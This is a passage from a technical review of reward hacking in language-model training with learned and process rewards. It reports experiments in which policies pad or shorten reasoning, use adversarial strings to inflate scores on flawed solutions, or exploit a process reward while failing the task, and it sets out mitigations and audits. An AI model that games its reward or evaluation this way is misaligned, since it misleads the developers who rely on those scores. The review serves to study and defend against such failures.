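Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this mismatch in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learned rewards had very low test error on comparisons, but policies trained on them scored well on the learned reward and poorly on the true one. The problem was worse when irrelevant features correlated with success, when labels were noisy, and when the reward model could observe only part of the state.

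Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same effect in language models in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for smaller ones. As a policy trained on a smaller model moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a further finding from that work, that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and related losses, which do not use a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete.

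### How policies exploit step rewards

All of that work concerned one score per response. A reward at every step gives the policy more scores to raise, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show several ways to raise them without doing the task better.

Tiwari and colleagues studied three public process reward models for mathematics, two from Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from Qwen (7 billion). They first looked for a fitting gap by editing solutions. Rephrasing or padding a solution usually changed its reward by less than 0.1, as it should. But when they attached a solution to an unrelated question, the Qwen model barely lowered the reward. The larger Skywork model typically lowered it by about 0.8, though it was weaker at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

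They then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, the average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the reward of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen model's reward fell.

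The last experiment tested the optimisation gap by training a small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. The process reward was its only feedback. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43 per cent of the increase in reward to style. Policies trained on the Skywork reward wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and those trained on the Qwen reward wrote very little, which left few places to make an error. Because the policy was small and AIME problems are very hard, it had few correct solutions to learn from. The experiment shows that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward without learning the task, but not how often this would happen with a stronger policy or easier problems.

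How a method combines the step scores affects which exploit pays. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Change to the solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Add ten empty steps that score 0.9 each | 11.8 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Keep only the first step | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing step rewards encourages padding. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a policy trained on summed step rewards learned to write only "thinking" steps, which tended to score well, and never solved the problem. The paper's remedy transforms the rewards so that the return from any step equals the lowest score from that step to the end. In the example shown, training with the transformed rewards lowered the probability of every step, and lowered it most at the first mistake.

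The Qwen model in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues takes the minimum of the step scores, which a policy can raise by removing steps but not by adding them. The policy's very short answers are what we would expect from that rule. The rule may also explain why the search for adversarial strings failed on this model, since an added phrase has to improve the worst step without lowering any other. The Skywork models use only the score at the last step. However, the two kinds of model also differ in training, and the researchers inserted the strings at different places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

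*ScalePRM* (2025) reports both padding and shortening in its experiments. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward and an overall verdict made up 60 per cent, policies wrote more and more steps. Another way of including the step scores led to single-step solutions unless the reward included a penalty based on the number of steps. Without constraints on the format, policies also learned to append solutions.

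The scores in the table resemble action values, which Jia and colleagues showed can mislead when summed. Log-ratio rewards are changes in value, so an empty step gets a positive reward only if the reward model assigns its tokens a higher probability than the reference model does. This removes one incentive to pad an answer, but a reward model that has learned to associate certain phrases with success can still reward them each time they appear. These experiments used explicit scores or written judgements, so they provide only indirect evidence about implicit rewards.

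A model may start exploiting a reward only late in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent learned to edit video using tools and received a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often used up its allowance before producing a result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. When the reward counted how many human points a critique covered, the model wrote far too many points. A measure that also penalised excess points worked until the model began repeating identical critiques.

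### When the total is fixed but the split is noisy

Dividing a score too finely can destabilise training even if the total stays the same. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem. It kept a reward model that scores whole responses and split each score in two stages. It first divided the score among sentences by replacing each sentence with alternatives and measuring how much the score changed. A small network then divided each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits.

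Late in training, splitting the score by token moved the policy furthest from the reference policy, with an average KL divergence of 0.0090. The average was 0.0084 for the two-stage method, 0.0062 when the score was split by sentence, and 0.0052 with a single score per response. In one run with a high learning rate, two earlier token-level methods kept moving away from the reference policy while their training reward fell below zero. The two-stage method did not collapse in that setting.

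The evidence that the two-stage method is steadier is weaker than those figures suggest. Early in training, the objective changed by an average of 0.0010 per step with both stages and 0.0062 with tokens alone, but the reported standard deviations were much larger, at 0.013 and 0.023. The collapse came from a single illustrative run. Still, the result is consistent with iStar performing better when it rewarded whole actions instead of tokens.

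Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution can't correct the reward model's errors. If the original score favours a bad response, the sentence and token rewards will too.

### What developers have reported

Developers of released models rarely publish controlled comparisons of reward types, but some have explained their choices. DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct. They also found that automatic labels were not good enough and that human labelling could not scale. They cited the risk of exploitation mentioned earlier, and added that retraining the reward model would use more computation and complicate the pipeline. They did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers,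 which fits the pattern in the best-of-N experiments.

In the same month, Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi k1.5 achieved strong results without process reward models or a value function. Its developers objected to assigning credit to individual steps. A value function would penalise a step that lowers the chance of success, but they wanted the model to try wrong approaches and learn to recover from them, which rewarding only the final answer allows.

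DeepSeek later returned to judging the reasoning in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), a model for writing proofs. Checking final answers is not enough to label proofs, because a proof often has no final number and a correct number can follow from bad reasoning. Instead, a language model grades each proof, and the grade serves as the reward. Since the grader could arrive at the right grade by inventing faults, DeepSeek also trained it to report only faults that a second check confirms. The reward is still one grade per proof, so this method improves outcome supervision but does not provide a dense reward.

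These three reports are evidence about how much effort a method takes as much as about its accuracy, because a team that abandons a method after a few attempts has shown that the method was not worth the effort in that set-up. None of them compared the implicit rewards described here with rewards based on outcomes alone at full scale.

### A certificate for true improvement

Bui and colleagues give a condition under which a policy update is certain to improve the true outcome and not only the learned score. Let $J^*(\theta)$ be the expected terminal outcome of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $u$ be the change that an update makes to those parameters. Assume that the learned objective $J_{\hat R}$ stays close to a rising straight-line function of the true one, at both the old and the new policy:

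$$\big|J_{\hat R}-aJ^*-b\big|\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}, \qquad a>0.$$

Then

$$a\big[J^*(\theta+u)-J^*(\theta)\big]\ \ge\ g^\top u-\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{credit}}\|u\|+\tfrac12 L\|u\|^2+2\varepsilon_{\text{out}}\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the gain we predict from the agents' local gradient $g$. We subtract three allowances for error from this gain. The credit error $\varepsilon_{\text{credit}}$ limits how far $g$ can be from the gradient of the learned objective, and the curvature $L$ limits how quickly that gradient can change during the update. The calibration error $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ counts twice because the learned objective may be too low for the old policy and too high for the new one. If the predicted gain exceeds the total of these allowances, the true outcome must improve.

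Suppose $J^*$ is the win rate and $a=2$, so that raising the win rate by 10 percentage points raises the score by 0.2. The gradient has length 1 and the update follows it exactly. The credit error is 0.2, $L$ is 4 and the calibration error is 0.02.

| Size of update | Predicted gain | Credit error | Curvature | Calibration | Lower limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.04 | −0.005 |
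| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

An update of 0.20 guarantees a gain of 0.04 in the score, and therefore at least 2 percentage points in the win rate. A larger update lacks this guarantee because of curvature. A much smaller update also lacks it, because the predicted gain shrinks but the allowance for calibration error does not. If the calibration error were 0.04, no update would guarantee a gain.

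Calibration here is stricter than ranking episodes correctly, because it concerns averages over everything a policy does. As the earlier choice between a safe return and a gamble showed, a score can order every episode correctly and still rank the wrong policy higher. Bui and colleagues leave the calibration of IMAP's score to future work.

A team could easily measure only part of the certificate. It can compute $u$ exactly and estimate $g^\top u$ from the battles just played. The credit error is harder to measure. With full returns, the shared team advantage gives an unbiased estimate of the learned objective's gradient, so in principle one could compare the two gradients, but for a large network sampling noise may be bigger than the difference. The tight bound on the credit error in the earlier section doesn't help directly, because it measures length by changes in trajectory probabilities,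 while the certificate uses ordinary length in parameter space. To estimate $L$, a team can measure the curvature along one update, but there is no useful upper bound on the curvature of a neural network.

Measuring the calibration error requires battles with both policies. For a win rate near 50 per cent, 10,000 battles give a standard error of half a percentage point, or 0.01 in the score. But with that many battles for each policy, we can compare the win rates directly. We also need to set the constants $a$ and $b$ beforehand, using other policies. If we chose them afterwards, a rising line would fit both points whenever the true outcome and the learned score had both risen, so the certificate would be circular.

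The certificate is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for approving updates. If the learned score rises as predicted while wins fall, the calibration is at fault. If the learned score does not rise, the likely causes are credit error, curvature or too few samples. Neither check can detect a labelling gap, because $J^*$ is the measured outcome, not the intended one.

### Refreshing the reward on new episodes

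Retraining the reward model on the current policy's episodes addresses the optimisation gap directly, because behaviour that was rare in the old data is common in these episodes. PRIME's experiments support this, since accuracy fell when the reward model was frozen and rose when it was updated.

Gao and colleagues compared reward-model scores with verified accuracy during training. On all four models, DistRL had a higher reward-model score and higher accuracy than GRPO. Accuracy differed by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and the updates used the verified outcome as well as the learned reward. Still, the two measures moved together, unlike in the experiments on exploitation.

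Refreshing the reward model works only if the new episodes contain something to learn from. Answers from the policy that earned high process rewards while solving fewer than 4 per cent of problems would be ideal counterexamples for a reward model trained on outcomes. But if the policy solves each problem 4 per cent of the time, only 15 per cent of groups of four answers contain a correct one. A pairwise loss would have to discard the other 85 per cent. Cross-entropy could use them, but with so few successes it needs the kind of balancing that Gao and colleagues found necessary.

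### Keeping the true outcome in the update

PRIME, iStar and DistRL all add the learned reward to an advantage computed from the real outcome, so a policy that exploits the step rewards is still penalized when it fails the task. This penalty disappears when every answer in a group fails, because the outcome advantages are then all zero and the learned reward alone determines the update. PRIME avoids this by discarding questions that the policy nearly always fails.

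The video-editing agent shows that including the outcome may not prevent exploitation if the weight on the process reward stays fixed. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* therefore reduced that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trained on the outcome alone. This mitigated the exploitation, and the agent kept some of the habits the process reward had taught it, such as longer reasoning and more frequent reflection. Its average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone from the start, so the results don't show that the process reward helped much.

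### Staying near the data

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and so near the responses that the reward model was trained on. The worthless trick from earlier makes up 1 per cent of responses and gets a reward 0.5 higher than an ordinary attempt. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of using the trick by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The policy therefore uses it 2.7 per cent of the time with $\beta=0.5$, 60 per cent with $\beta=0.1$, and 99.6 per cent with $\beta=0.05$.

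However, the penalty limits the damage from a reward error without correcting the reward, and it holds back real improvements as well as tricks. A better method that was equally rare and earned the same reward would also stay at 2.7 per cent under the strong penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with this kind of regularisation, a learned reward with low error does not in general guarantee good behaviour. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a tighter KL limit made every method steadier, but token-level rewards still fluctuated more than the two-stage split.

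### Auditing against held-out outcomes

The simplest audit is to plot the learned score and the true outcome for the current policy throughout training, and to stop or change the reward when they diverge. For the video-editing agent, this would have shown the divergence soon after update 30. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 60 to 55 per cent at two standard errors takes nearly 800 episodes at each checkpoint. Their outcomes should stay out of the reward model's training data. The episodes have to come from the current policy, because accuracy on old pairs reveals little about behaviour the policy has recently discovered.

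Some problems take less work to find before training begins. A team can paraphrase the responses, attach solutions to the wrong questions or add empty steps, then check whether the reward changes as it should. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a repair in which the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments before scoring. This blocks an exploit they had already seen, but a policy may find another.

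An audit can't detect a gap between the labels and the intended objective if it measures the same outcome as the labels. For example, if both rely on a cleaning robot's camera, a robot that hides dirt from the camera will always pass. Finding the hidden dirt requires a different measurement, such as checking under the carpet.
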